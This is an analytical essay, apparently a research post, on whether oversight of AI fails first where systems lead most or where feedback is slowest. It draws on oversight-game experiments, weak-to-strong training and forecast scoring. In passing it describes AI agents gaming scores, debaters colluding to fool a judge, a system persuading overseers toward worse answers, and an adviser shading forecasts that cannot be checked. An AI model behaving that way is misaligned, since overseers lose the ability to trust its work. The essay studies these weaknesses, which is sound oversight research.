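The slope can differ between the two roles, and this matters more than the three phases. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched and both gain 200 points of general ability. If each general point adds one point to the Guard's skill and two to the Houdini's, the Houdini pulls 200 points ahead and the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slopes are swapped, the Guard's chance rises to 76%. So the same progress in AI can make oversight better in one task and worse in another. The difference in slopes matters mainly for overseers that are AI systems or have AI help, because people don't gain 200 points of general ability between model releases.

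### The debate game

In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. A third model, the Guard, reads the debate and chooses a side without seeing the source material. The questions came from four existing collections, 20 from each.

On one collection, designed to test whether models repeat common human misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not do better against them. Two of the other collections gave similar results, and on the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. This is encouraging for oversight but counts slightly against the lead view, because the results depended on the judge's ability rather than on how far ahead the debaters were. Debate may produce this result by design, since a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. Engels and colleagues point out that debate wouldn't work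 if the debaters cooperated to fool the judge.

They then used the fitted lines to predict how often oversight would succeed when the system is 400 general points above its overseer. The judge in the debate game would succeed 51.7% of the time, but a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the judge adds almost nothing at this gap. The predictions for the other three games were lower, between 9.4% and 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games.

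The prediction is also an extrapolation. The 14 models in the experiments scored between 1103 and 1377 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, well behind current systems. The measure of the lead itself depends on human judgement, because Chatbot Arena's scores come from people's votes. A model that wins votes by writing pleasantly will look more capable than it is.

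The results do show that the size of the lead alone isn't enough to predict whether oversight will work, because the slopes varied considerably from game to game. In a game about reviewing code, for example, extra ability helped Houdinis much more than Guards. Oversight might therefore not fail first in the field where AI has the largest lead, if the work there is easy to check.

### Crossing the gap in small steps

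Perhaps nobody has to oversee a much stronger system directly. One reader of Hubinger's post argued that each aligned generation of AI can help align the next, which will be only slightly smarter. Engels and colleagues call a version of this "nested scalable oversight" and have worked out when it helps.

Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability each win half the time, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for either player. An overseer facing a system 400 points stronger then succeeds 9% of the time. Adding an intermediate system halfway between them lowers the chance to about 6%. The overseer has to succeed against the intermediate, and the intermediate, once trusted, has to succeed against the target. Each has a 24% chance because each faces a 200-point gap.

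Now suppose the game favours overseers so much that, at equal ability, the Guard is 400 points ahead. A Houdini 400 general points stronger is then evenly matched with the Guard, so direct oversight succeeds half the time. With one intermediate system, the Guard is 200 points ahead in each of two contests and wins each 76% of the time, so oversight succeeds about 58% of the time overall. With two intermediates, the chance falls slightly to 56%, because the Guard must win three contests instead of two.

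So small steps help only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight, and even then there can be too many of them. The calculation also treats the contests as independent, which is optimistic if one missed flaw makes the next harder to find.

Hubinger replied to the reader that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Whether the gap widens depends on the units. If every new model can do tasks twice as long as the last one, the gap grows in hours but stays at one doubling. Oversight depends on how often the older model can catch the newer one's errors, which neither unit measures.

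### Every game has a referee

All four games in the experiments end with a winner. In debate, the question has a known answer. In a simulated crisis at an AI company, a language model narrates and decides at the end whether the AI system escaped. The Elo scores are calculated from win rates, which require a verdict in each game. The framework therefore can't represent a ten-year industrial policy that experts still disagree about when it ends.

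The results are still relevant to fields with slow feedback, because a debate judge, like a minister, has to decide before learning the answer. The judge is scored only afterwards, so judges may perform just as well on questions that nobody can score. But there are reasons to doubt this. Researchers can write an answer key only for questions that someone has already settled, and the models probably learned from text by people who knew the answers. A judge who is good at spotting common misconceptions may also be bad at spotting a mistaken strategy, because no one has compiled a list of mistaken strategies.

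The crisis game looks most like strategy, but its referee's verdict is the least trustworthy. The referee is a language model that decides whether a plan succeeded by judging what would plausibly happen. If it shares the players' mistaken beliefs, the player with the more plausible plan wins, even if that plan would fail in reality.

The experiments support the lead view on tasks where the answer can be checked, but they can't rule out the slow-feedback view because the MIT group varied only the lead. To compare the two causes, researchers would have to vary the lead and the delay separately.

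### Training a strong system on weak judgements

So far the lead view has assumed that overseers who can't judge a system's work can't train it well either. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested that assumption in 2023 by having small models stand in for people and large models stand in for superhuman AI. The experiment has three parts:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and measure how well it does. Call this the weak performance.
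2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. Its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it can do. This is the ceiling.

The "performance gap recovered" is (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak). If the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the training has recovered half of the gap. A score of zero means the large model does no better than its supervisor.

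Large models consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that encouraged it to trust its own confident predictions. Burns and colleagues argue that the large model already understands the task well, so the weak supervisor only has to show which part of the model's knowledge people want it to use.

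If this method worked everywhere, a large lead would matter much less, and might even help. But it did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to the way developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues also expect real superhuman systems to be harder cases. Their large models had learned from text written by people who could do the tasks well, but a superhuman system's knowledge may not come from such text. A superhuman system may also be better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's mistakes.

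Later results are mixed. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), supervision improved a model more when the supervisor was closer to it in size, as the lead view predicts. But larger models also gained more than smaller ones, so some of the benefit came from the supervised model's own ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures corrupted in 19 ways. In 11 of them, the large model did worse than the weak model that had supervised it. A change in the data caused these failures without a wider lead, which is worrying for strategy, where the next decision rarely resembles the last.

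In a study by Wen and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with a small open model supervising a larger one. They recovered at best 23% of the performance gap. Nine AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6 and sharing their findings, recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' best methods also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, they could not distinguish its effect from noise. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

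Wen and colleagues chose this problem partly because its results can be scored. They had the correct labels, so they could tell the agents how much of the gap each attempt had recovered, and the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. An official training a strategy system on her own judgements has no such score. Even if the system had recovered 97% of the gap between her judgement and the best possible advice, she wouldn't know it, and she would still have to decide whether to follow its recommendation.

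## How delay and capability lead combine in a simple model

Unlike a chess player, an official who trains a strategy system on her own judgements has no score to check them against. In March 2026 Magnus Carlsen headed the human rating list with 2840 points, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), while Chessdom's *New record* put the chess engine Stockfish at 3707 on a list for computers. If the two lists were directly comparable, the Elo formula would give Carlsen less than one point from a hundred games. They are only roughly comparable, because engines earn these ratings against other engines, but Stockfish is clearly stronger.

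With a gap that large, people are poor judges of single moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a position in which most players would capture with a rook on the kingside. AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, instead moved its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. It calculated that this was the only way to keep an advantage. Someone grading by judgement would probably have marked the move down. But as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out, anyone can see who won the game. So in chess, a large capability lead makes grading by judgement unreliable, but a prompt outcome makes up for it.

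But a game's result doesn't show which moves were mistakes. Fluri and colleagues searched for mistakes in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, using rules that an amateur can apply. For example, an engine's estimate of its chances shouldn't change much after it plays the move it thinks best. In about 0.03% of 400,000 positions, Leela's estimate changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In one position from a master-level game, its recommended move was a blunder that cut Black's estimated winning chances from 68% to zero. An engine that blunders this rarely still beats people almost every time, so people couldn't find these mistakes from its results alone.

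A lead can also shrink when people learn from the AI. Schut and colleagues identified ideas that AlphaZero used and human players apparently didn't, and showed examples to four grandmasters. Afterwards, the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. But they were some of the best players in the world, and they could assume that AlphaZero's moves were worth learning, which a minister studying an AI system's strategy can't do.

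### An illustrative model

A small mathematical model can only illustrate how delay and capability lead might combine when neither is as extreme as in chess. Nobody has measured the numbers in the model, and they matter less than how the results change as those numbers vary.

An overseer compares two answers, one of which is better by exactly 1 unit of quality. She doesn't observe this difference directly. She gets a reading of it, which is the true difference plus a random error from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and she picks whichever answer the reading favours. Call the standard deviation of the error the "noise". She picks the better answer with probability

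accuracy = Φ(1/noise),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With a noise of 1 she is right 84% of the time, and as the noise grows her accuracy falls towards 50%.

If she grades by judgement, the noise is *s*(1 + *L*). Here *L* is the AI system's capability lead, scaled so that a lead of 1 doubles the noise, and *s* is how hard the work is to judge when there is no lead. We set *s* to 1 where feedback is fast and 3 where it is slow, because people who rarely find out whether they were right tend to remain poor judges. Slow feedback and a stronger AI system therefore both increase the noise.

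If outcomes are available, they give her a second reading with a noise of 0.5, which doesn't depend on the lead. She combines the two readings by inverse-variance weighting, which means giving each a weight of 1/noise², so that the more precise reading counts for more. The combined noise is

1/√(1/(judgement noise)² + 1/0.5²).

In the fast domain with a lead of 3, the judgement noise is 4, so by judgement alone she is right Φ(0.25), or 60%, of the time. Once she also has outcomes, the sum under the square root is 0.0625 + 4, so the combined noise is about 0.496 and she is right 98% of the time.

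| How often the overseer picks the better answer | No lead (*L* = 0) | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast domain, by judgement alone | 84% | 60% |
| Fast domain, with outcomes | 99% | 98% |
| Slow domain, by judgement alone | 63% | 53% |

In the fast domain, the overseer's accuracy never falls below almost 98%, because however far ahead the system gets, she can rely on the outcome reading, which is that accurate by itself. A chess spectator is in this position. In the slow domain there is no such minimum, and her accuracy starts at 63% even when the system is no better than she is. In the fast domain, her judgement alone would be that inaccurate only after AI had gained a lead of 2.

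### Which domain fails first

Suppose oversight fails when accuracy drops below 60%, which happens when the noise reaches about 3.95. In the slow domain, the noise is 3(1 + *L*), so it reaches 3.95 at a lead of about 0.32. In the fast domain, judged by eye alone, the noise is 1 + *L*, so it reaches 3.95 at a lead of about 2.95. If both leads start at zero and grow steadily, the lead in the fast domain has to grow about nine times as fast for oversight to fail there first.

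This comparison applies only to aspects of work that can't be checked against outcomes, such as whether a patch will be easy to maintain. If tests can check everything that matters about a patch, oversight of it never fails in this model, no matter how quickly the lead grows.

The ratio of nine depends heavily on the cut-off. If failure means dropping below 55%, the slow domain fails at a lead of about 1.65 and the other at about 6.96, a ratio of about four. If it means dropping below 62%, the ratio is about 25. With a cut-off of 70%, the slow domain had already failed before any AI system arrived, which is the old objection that nobody could ever grade this advice. But the ratio is always above three, the ratio between the two values of *s*, so the slow domain fails at a smaller lead wherever the cut-off is.

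Someone who thinks the lead matters more should probably question the assumption that it does the same proportional damage everywhere. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* found that the effect of extra capability varied a lot across oversight games. If a lead of 1 quadrupled the noise in software but only doubled it in strategy, the lead in software would have to grow only about three times as fast as the lead in strategy. That is plausible, given how uneven AI skill already is.

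The values of *s* are also open to challenge. The 71% agreement among GDPval's professionals would fit independent graders who are each right about 82% of the time, close to the 84% that a value of 1 gives, so a value near 1 is possible for everyday professional work. For judgements about which research will matter, *s* may be much higher. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which different reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. It also cites a later analysis that found no correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often those papers were cited. The analysis might have found a correlation if it had included rejected papers, since accepted ones are presumably closer in quality.

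### When the worse answer looks better

The model so far assumes that the overseer's errors are random, which makes the slow domain look too easy to fix. If a hundred reviewers each judge with a noise of 3 and their errors are independent, their average has a noise of 0.3, and they would pick the better answer more than 99.9% of the time. Under this assumption, a ministry could solve the problem by hiring more reviewers.

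If the worse answer is more polished, reviewers may have a bias *b*, the amount by which it looks better than it is. The reading then centres on 1 − *b* instead of 1, and accuracy becomes Φ((1 − *b*)/noise). With a bias of 0.5, a single reviewer in the slow domain is right 57% of the time, and averaging a hundred reviewers raises this to 95%. With a bias of 1.5, a single reviewer is right 43% of the time, and averaging a hundred lowers this to 5%.

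More judgements reduce the noise but not the bias. If the bias is smaller than the real difference in quality, the reviewers still reach the right ranking. If it is larger, every extra reviewer makes them more certain of the wrong one. The worst case is therefore a pair of answers close in quality where one is much more polished.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority becomes almost infallible as it grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. But voters share evidence, concepts and methods, so their errors aren't independent, even if they never talk to each other. For example, the shared evidence might point the right way on 70% of questions and mislead voters on the other 30%. If each voter is right 60% of the time in the first case and 40%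 in the second, a single voter is right 54% of the time overall. The majority of a very large crowd approaches 70% but can't exceed it, because it is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

Using AI systems as the reviewers could make the bias worse. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that an author who games one human reviewer gains nothing with the next, whereas AI reviewers trained on similar data are likely to share their biases. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) gives an example from chess of the kind of bias to worry about. A language model acting as judge gave nearly perfect marks for relevance and completeness to a fluent commentary that didn't match the position on the board.

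The proposed remedy is to split the commentary into single claims and use an engine to check the factual ones, such as whether a move is legal or a piece is under attack. This restores something like an outcome to grade against. It doesn't work for claims about plans or how well the pieces cooperate, which computation alone can't settle, so some of the commentary has to be graded by judgement even though every chess game has a definite result.

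Having the same reviewers look harder doesn't always help either. In one of the experiments in *Confirmation bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on oversight and concluded that the good results were probably due in part to evaluators knowing things the AI systems didn't. That advantage shrinks as the systems improve, which would appear in the model as a growing capability lead.

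Bias can make oversight fail even where feedback is fast, if overseers weight the evidence badly. Suppose they average a hundred judgements, each with a noise of 1 and a bias of 1.5 toward the worse answer, and combine the average with one outcome. Inverse-variance weighting accounts for noise but not bias, so it gives the average 25 times the weight of the outcome. The overseers then pick the worse answer almost every time, although they would have picked the better one 98% of the time using the outcome alone. A developer who trains a system on many ratings and a few real results could make this mistake.

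The capability lead probably affects the bias in overseers' judgments as well as the noise. Overseers find it harder to check a system with a large lead in economics, but they do no worse than guess. A system that has become very good at writing what its readers like can push its overseers' accuracy below 50%.

### Failing, being noticed and doing harm

"Where oversight fails first" could mean where overseers first lose the ability to tell better work from worse, where anyone first notices the loss, or where the loss first does serious harm. These may be different places. For example, people lost the ability to judge the best chess engines' moves years ago, and the results made that obvious right away, but it did no serious harm.

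The model's calculation is about losing the ability, and on the numbers above that happens first in the slow domain.

To notice that oversight is failing, people need something to compare the overseers' verdicts with. Suppose the overseers' accuracy in a domain with fast feedback has dropped from 84% to 60%. If they compare 50 verdicts with outcomes, they will find about 30 matches instead of the earlier 42, a large enough drop to notice. A ministry that chooses between two ten-year plans once a decade would need five centuries to make 50 such choices, and it would never see how the rejected plans would have turned out. People will therefore tend to notice failures first where feedback is fast, whether oversight actually fails first where feedback is slowest or where AI is strongest. A lack of known failures in strategy is very weak evidence that oversight works there.

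Harm depends on how much people rely on the AI's work and whether they can undo the mistakes. Overseers who choose correctly 84% of the time but make a thousand times as many decisions will make far more mistakes in total than overseers who choose correctly 55% of the time. This is a reason to expect early harm in software, where AI systems already do a lot of the work, though people can usually repair software quickly. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment research the harm could come before the correction. The same may be true in a military crisis.

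### Where the two views part

Both views can accept this model and still disagree about what to put into it. Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Can late outcomes grade advice? If a ten-year plan eventually produced a result with a noise of 0.5, overseers in the slow domain would be right 98% of the time, ten years after they needed to be. If the result is as hard to read as the plan was, with a noise of 3, they would reach only 68%, even with no lead. People who blame slow feedback expect late results to be of little use for one or both of these reasons.

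2. Can anything replace outcomes? The replacement doesn't have to be very good. If overseers had a check with a noise of 2 on the day of the decision, and the lead didn't affect it, they would never fall below 69% in the slow domain. But an AI system might learn to pass the check without giving better advice, as some systems have learned to game tests, and then the check would add bias instead of a floor.

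3. Does AI gain a lead where feedback is slow? In the model, oversight of strategy fails at a lead of about a third of a unit, so even modest progress would be enough. If AI skill in strategy stays level with people's while it races ahead in mathematics and code, the fast domains could still fail first, at least in the parts that proofs and tests don't cover. The answer also depends on which skill is growing, since a system could get much better at persuading officials without getting better at strategy.

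4. What does the record show? Researchers have already caught overseers approving bad work, and the two views predict different patterns in where that happens. But researchers can catch an overseer's mistake only if they know the right answer, so most of the known cases will come from tasks with an answer key. A list of such cases could make the lead look like the main cause even if the worst failures were in strategy.

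## How far late outcomes can still grade advice

The first of these questions is the hardest test for the slow-feedback view, because much advice that nobody can grade today will be easier to grade later. A memo that recommends an export subsidy usually implies that certain firms will expand, that a rival government won't retaliate and that the cost will stay below some figure. Six months later, officials can check at least some of these predictions.

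Oversight could work with a lag. Officials would record a memo's predictions when they receive it, score them as the results come in, and use the scores to decide which system to consult next. This is easier with AI systems than with human advisers, because a system can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon. Developers could also train on the results. They already hear from some users weeks later, and a chatbot could ask a user after six weeks how its advice worked out.

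Some work would still be impossible to grade by late outcomes. For example, experts may still disagree about whether a research agenda was any good two years after someone proposed it. But where late results are clear, they help a great deal, as they did in the model.

### What the Brier score rewards

Anyone who wants to score predictions needs a rule that an adviser can't beat by shading the numbers. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, is such a rule. If an event has a true chance *p* and the adviser says *f*, the expected score is

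*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first part comes from randomness in the outcome, and no adviser can reduce it. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only if *f* equals *p*. An adviser who thinks the probability is 60% therefore expects the best score from saying 60%, even if the minister would rather hear 80%. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

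Under the same formula, if one adviser always knows the true chance and the other is always 10 percentage points off, their expected scores differ by 0.1², or 0.01. For a gap of 0.05, the second adviser would have to be off by about 22 points. So a gap of 0.05 is large, and a gap of 0.01 is closer to what separates two competent advisers.

Scores are comparable only if the advisers answer the same questions. Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, but someone who always says 0% scores almost perfectly on easy questions, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon.

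### How many questions it takes

Chance affects every score, so it takes many questions to show that one adviser is really better than another. The usual formula for the number of questions is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/*g*)².

Here *g* is the true gap between the advisers' average scores, and *s* is the standard deviation across questions of the difference between their scores. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of declaring a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

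If *s* is 0.15, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes (2.8 × 3)², or about 71 questions. A gap of 0.01 is one-fifth the size and takes 25 times as many, (2.8 × 15)², or 1,764. The 0.15 is an assumption, and *s* varies with the questions. For the two forecasters described earlier, who say 60% and 70% about events with a true chance of 60%, *s* is about 0.10, and detecting the 0.01 gap between them takes about 750 questions.

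An adviser who makes one ten-year forecast a month would need almost six years to make 71 of them, and the last would come due ten years after that. At the same rate, making 1,764 forecasts and waiting for the last to come due would take 157 years. An AI system could make all 1,764 on the same day, and they would all come due ten years later.

However, forecasts made on the same day about the same decade aren't independent. A single financial crisis could decide hundreds of them at once. If the differences between the two advisers' scores have a correlation of ρ between any two questions, then *n* questions are worth only

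*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 1,764 questions are worth about 20, and no number of questions is ever worth more than 20, because the limit is 1/ρ. Even the 71 independent questions are out of reach unless the correlation is below about 0.014. Asking more questions doesn't solve this. Overseers need outcomes from different decades, or from parts of the world that don't share the same shocks.

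A minister may not need this much proof, though. If she has to choose one of two systems anyway, she can take the one with the better record so far. With a true gap of 0.05, she would choose correctly 84% of the time after nine independent questions. With a gap of 0.01, she would need 225 for the same accuracy, which is far fewer than a formal test requires but still a lot of questions that take ten years to resolve. Late outcomes are therefore a fairly good way to spot a terrible adviser, but a poor way to rank two decent ones.

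Questions that resolve within months would supply the numbers much sooner, but skill at them may not carry over to slower ones. The forecaster Sempere writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that assuming "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for short-range forecasts and possibly a bad one for long-range ones. Forecasters may not know where they picked up such habits, which makes the habits hard to stop using.

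### What the long-range records show

Few people have kept records that would allow such a test. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, because many were too vague to judge and few forecasters had said how confident they were. Open Philanthropy notes that even precise forecasts can be impossible to check. The information may be secret or untrustworthy, or an agency may have stopped measuring something it measured reliably when the forecast was made.

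The best long-range record comes from forecasting questions that Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997, alongside his research for *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022, and published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They also correct a common misreading of the 2005 book. Its experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields, but they did better than chance, and the book had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

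The forecasters estimated how likely events were to happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test. The other was about which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters, in the paper's words, "a sporting chance". Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them experts on proliferation, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them experts on proliferation and nine on borders.

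| | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per time horizon | 42 | 40 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The proliferation experts did clearly better than the other forecasters. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. Their average score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years, but that was still better than the score of about 0.10 they would have got by always forecasting the true 25-year frequency of 12%. The border experts had no significant advantage over the other forecasters.

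Late outcomes can therefore separate good long-range advisers from worse ones, at least on one subject. On proliferation, the experts led by 0.40 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula, a difference that large takes about 49 independent questions to detect, and Tetlock and colleagues had 126 scores. On borders, the non-experts led by 0.08 standard deviations. A true difference that small would take about 1,225 independent questions to detect, and the study had only 120 scores, so it can't rule out a small difference in either direction.

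But the 126 scores amount to far fewer than 126 independent tests. They come from 42 questions asked over three time horizons, and many of the countries appeared in both years. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and used a scale with nothing between 0% and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the study a way to start a conversation.

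Official bodies can keep better records because they answer the same questions repeatedly. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the forecasts behind government budgets, publishes evaluations of its own past forecasts for the economy and public finances. Each forecast has a number and a date, which removes most of the problems that Open Philanthropy's study ran into. But the office forecasts about five years ahead and was founded in 2010, so it has been through only three five-year periods that don't overlap, and careful auditing can't make independent evidence arrive any faster.

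### The events that matter most

Late outcomes are least informative about rare disasters. Sempere gives the example of a world where a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. In a year without one, a forecaster who says 2% scores slightly worse than one who says 0%. The chance of 25 years without a pandemic is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so after 25 years the forecaster who said 0% will more often than not have the better record.

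Tetlock and colleagues found something similar in their forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the risk of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. No such war happened, so the experts scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 for the 10-year and 25-year forecasts combined (lower is better). If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the ranking would have reversed, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. Nobody knows how likely that was. Tetlock and colleagues say the true annual risk might have been 5%, or a billion times smaller.

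Using the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score helps a little. It gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(*f*) when an event they gave a chance of *f* happens. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 4.6 and one who said 10% gets 2.3, whereas their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. A forecaster who said 0% gets an unlimited penalty. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it penalizes advisers for dismissing them. But the penalty comes only after the catastrophe, so neither rule can show an overseer beforehand whether a system underrates the risk of war.

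### Grading a system that has been replaced

By the time ten-year outcomes arrive, nobody may be using the system that gave the advice. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of language models' capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch AI found that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leading model kept its place for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for about a year, and no later model had led for much more than three months. In Epoch AI's own table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the record on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later.

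By the time a forecast for next quarter can be checked, the model that made it will usually have lost the lead, though a ministry might well keep using it for two years after better ones appear. If the lead changes every seven weeks, about 74 models would hold it in the ten years it takes to see the results of an industrial policy.

Whether a lesson from late outcomes applies to later AI systems depends on what the lesson is about. Lessons about the overseers remain useful for a long time. If officials approved twenty plans and most failed for the same reason, such as unrealistic construction schedules, the officials can look for that mistake in the next system's plans. Developers can also train later systems on the outcomes, because the outcomes remain true. Plans outlast the systems that wrote them, so a government can use a retired system's bad grade to decide which current policies to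 review.

A grade is much weaker evidence of how far to trust the model's successor. Suppose the true gap in Brier score between two developers' best systems shifts by 0.01, in a random direction, whenever a new model takes the lead. The gap would typically move by about 0.014 in a quarter, which has about two such changes, and by about 0.086 over 74 changes, which is more than the gap of 0.05 that took 71 questions to detect. Real progress isn't a random walk, and one company may stay ahead for years because its methods are better. In that case, the record is evidence about the company's methods, which also change.

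A successor may also make different kinds of mistakes. Training the next system to avoid the errors that late outcomes have exposed leaves in place the errors they haven't exposed yet. Bowkis and colleagues described this problem for human reviewers, but it is milder here because a late outcome can expose an error that no reviewer would have noticed.

Late outcomes are most useful for grading an AI system when they arrive before the system is replaced. Much ordinary advice meets this condition, including advice on the export subsidy's first six months, but the ten-year plan does not. Replacement is less of a problem with human advisers. An economist who advises a finance ministry for thirty years can still be there when her first ten-year forecasts can be checked.

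### Outcomes with nothing to compare them to

Even if the same system were still in use, a result wouldn't necessarily show whether its advice was good. Unlike a forecast of what will happen, advice is a claim that one option is better than another, and people see only what happens under the option they choose.

A memo might say that a factory programme has a 60% chance of meeting its target with a subsidy and a 20% chance without one. If the government pays the subsidy, the outcome ten years later can be used to score the 60% forecast but not the 20% one. The case for the subsidy was the difference between the two forecasts. If the true chance without it was 55%, the subsidy had almost no effect, but the adviser's record would look the same.

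An adviser that wanted the subsidy approved could therefore understate the second number at no risk if it was sure the government would follow its advice. If there were a 10% chance that the government would refuse, the lie would carry a small expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.35², or about 0.012, on the Brier score. Overseers can increase the expected penalty for exaggeration by asking for forecasts under every option before anyone knows which one they will choose. They can also choose at random, for example by subsidising a random half of the eligible regions and comparing the two halves. Governments can do this with small grants but not with a national power grid.

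Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also recommend conditional forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. They argue that officials have made little use of forecasting partly because a 20% chance of some event doesn't tell them whether a particular action would change it. But the more useful a question is for a decision, the less likely anyone is to see the whole answer, because we can't observe what would have happened if officials had chosen differently.

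Good advice can even prevent the outcome that would have shown it was right. Sempere describes the "prevention paradox": a forecast shows that a risk is high, people act to reduce it, and the disaster doesn't happen, so the forecaster looks like an alarmist. Asking forecasters to estimate the risk if nobody acts would be fairer, but once people have acted, no outcome can show whether that estimate was right.

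### Passing the test without knowing anything

An adviser might also earn a good record without any knowledge. A common test for forecasters is calibration, or whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the events can pass this test, whatever happens. Alvaro Sandroni and others later showed the same for other tests.

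*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example in which a test compares a forecaster's average forecast of, say, rain with how often it has rained. An ignorant forecaster starts with 50%, then says 100% whenever his average forecast so far is too low and 0% whenever it is too high. If it rains on the first day, his forecasts add up to half a rainy day too few, so he says 100% for the second day. If it rains again, his total stays half a day too low, and if it doesn't, it becomes half a day too high. The total is never off by more than half a day, so after 50 days his average forecast is within one percentage point of the actual frequency.

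His forecasts are useless, and a stricter test would catch him. But the main theorem in the paper shows that there is always a way to pass, if three conditions hold:

1. The test is fair to real experts. Whatever the true probabilities are, someone who reports them passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
2. The test uses only the events so far and the forecasts the person has made along the way.
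3. The forecaster knows the test, or at least knows the odds with which the tester will choose each possible test.

If a test passes real experts with a probability of at least 1 − ε, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with a probability of at least 1 − ε − δ, for any δ above zero, by choosing his forecasts at random in a way that depends on the test. For example, if real experts pass 95% of the time, he can pass 94.9% of the time. This is true for every possible sequence of events, and collecting more data doesn't help.

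The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the events. A forecaster who knew the probabilities Nature was using could announce them and would pass under the first condition. By a version of the minimax theorem, a player in certain games does no worse by having to commit to a random strategy first. The forecaster must therefore have a single random strategy that does almost as well against everything Nature could do.

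This result applies only to a tester who examines one adviser and asks whether he knows the true probabilities. She can still use late outcomes to rank two advisers on the same questions. Under the Brier formula, an adviser who knows the true probabilities has a better expected score than one who doesn't, however the second one randomises. If neither knows anything, the ranking shows only which is less bad.

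She can also drop one of the conditions. Requiring an average Brier score below 0.20 would catch the rain forecaster on many sequences. But it would also fail an honest expert on events as unpredictable as coin tosses, for which nobody can expect a score below 0.25, and so break the first condition. If she keeps her test secret, the forecaster can't tailor his forecasts to it, and Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single random strategy passes every fair test of this kind.

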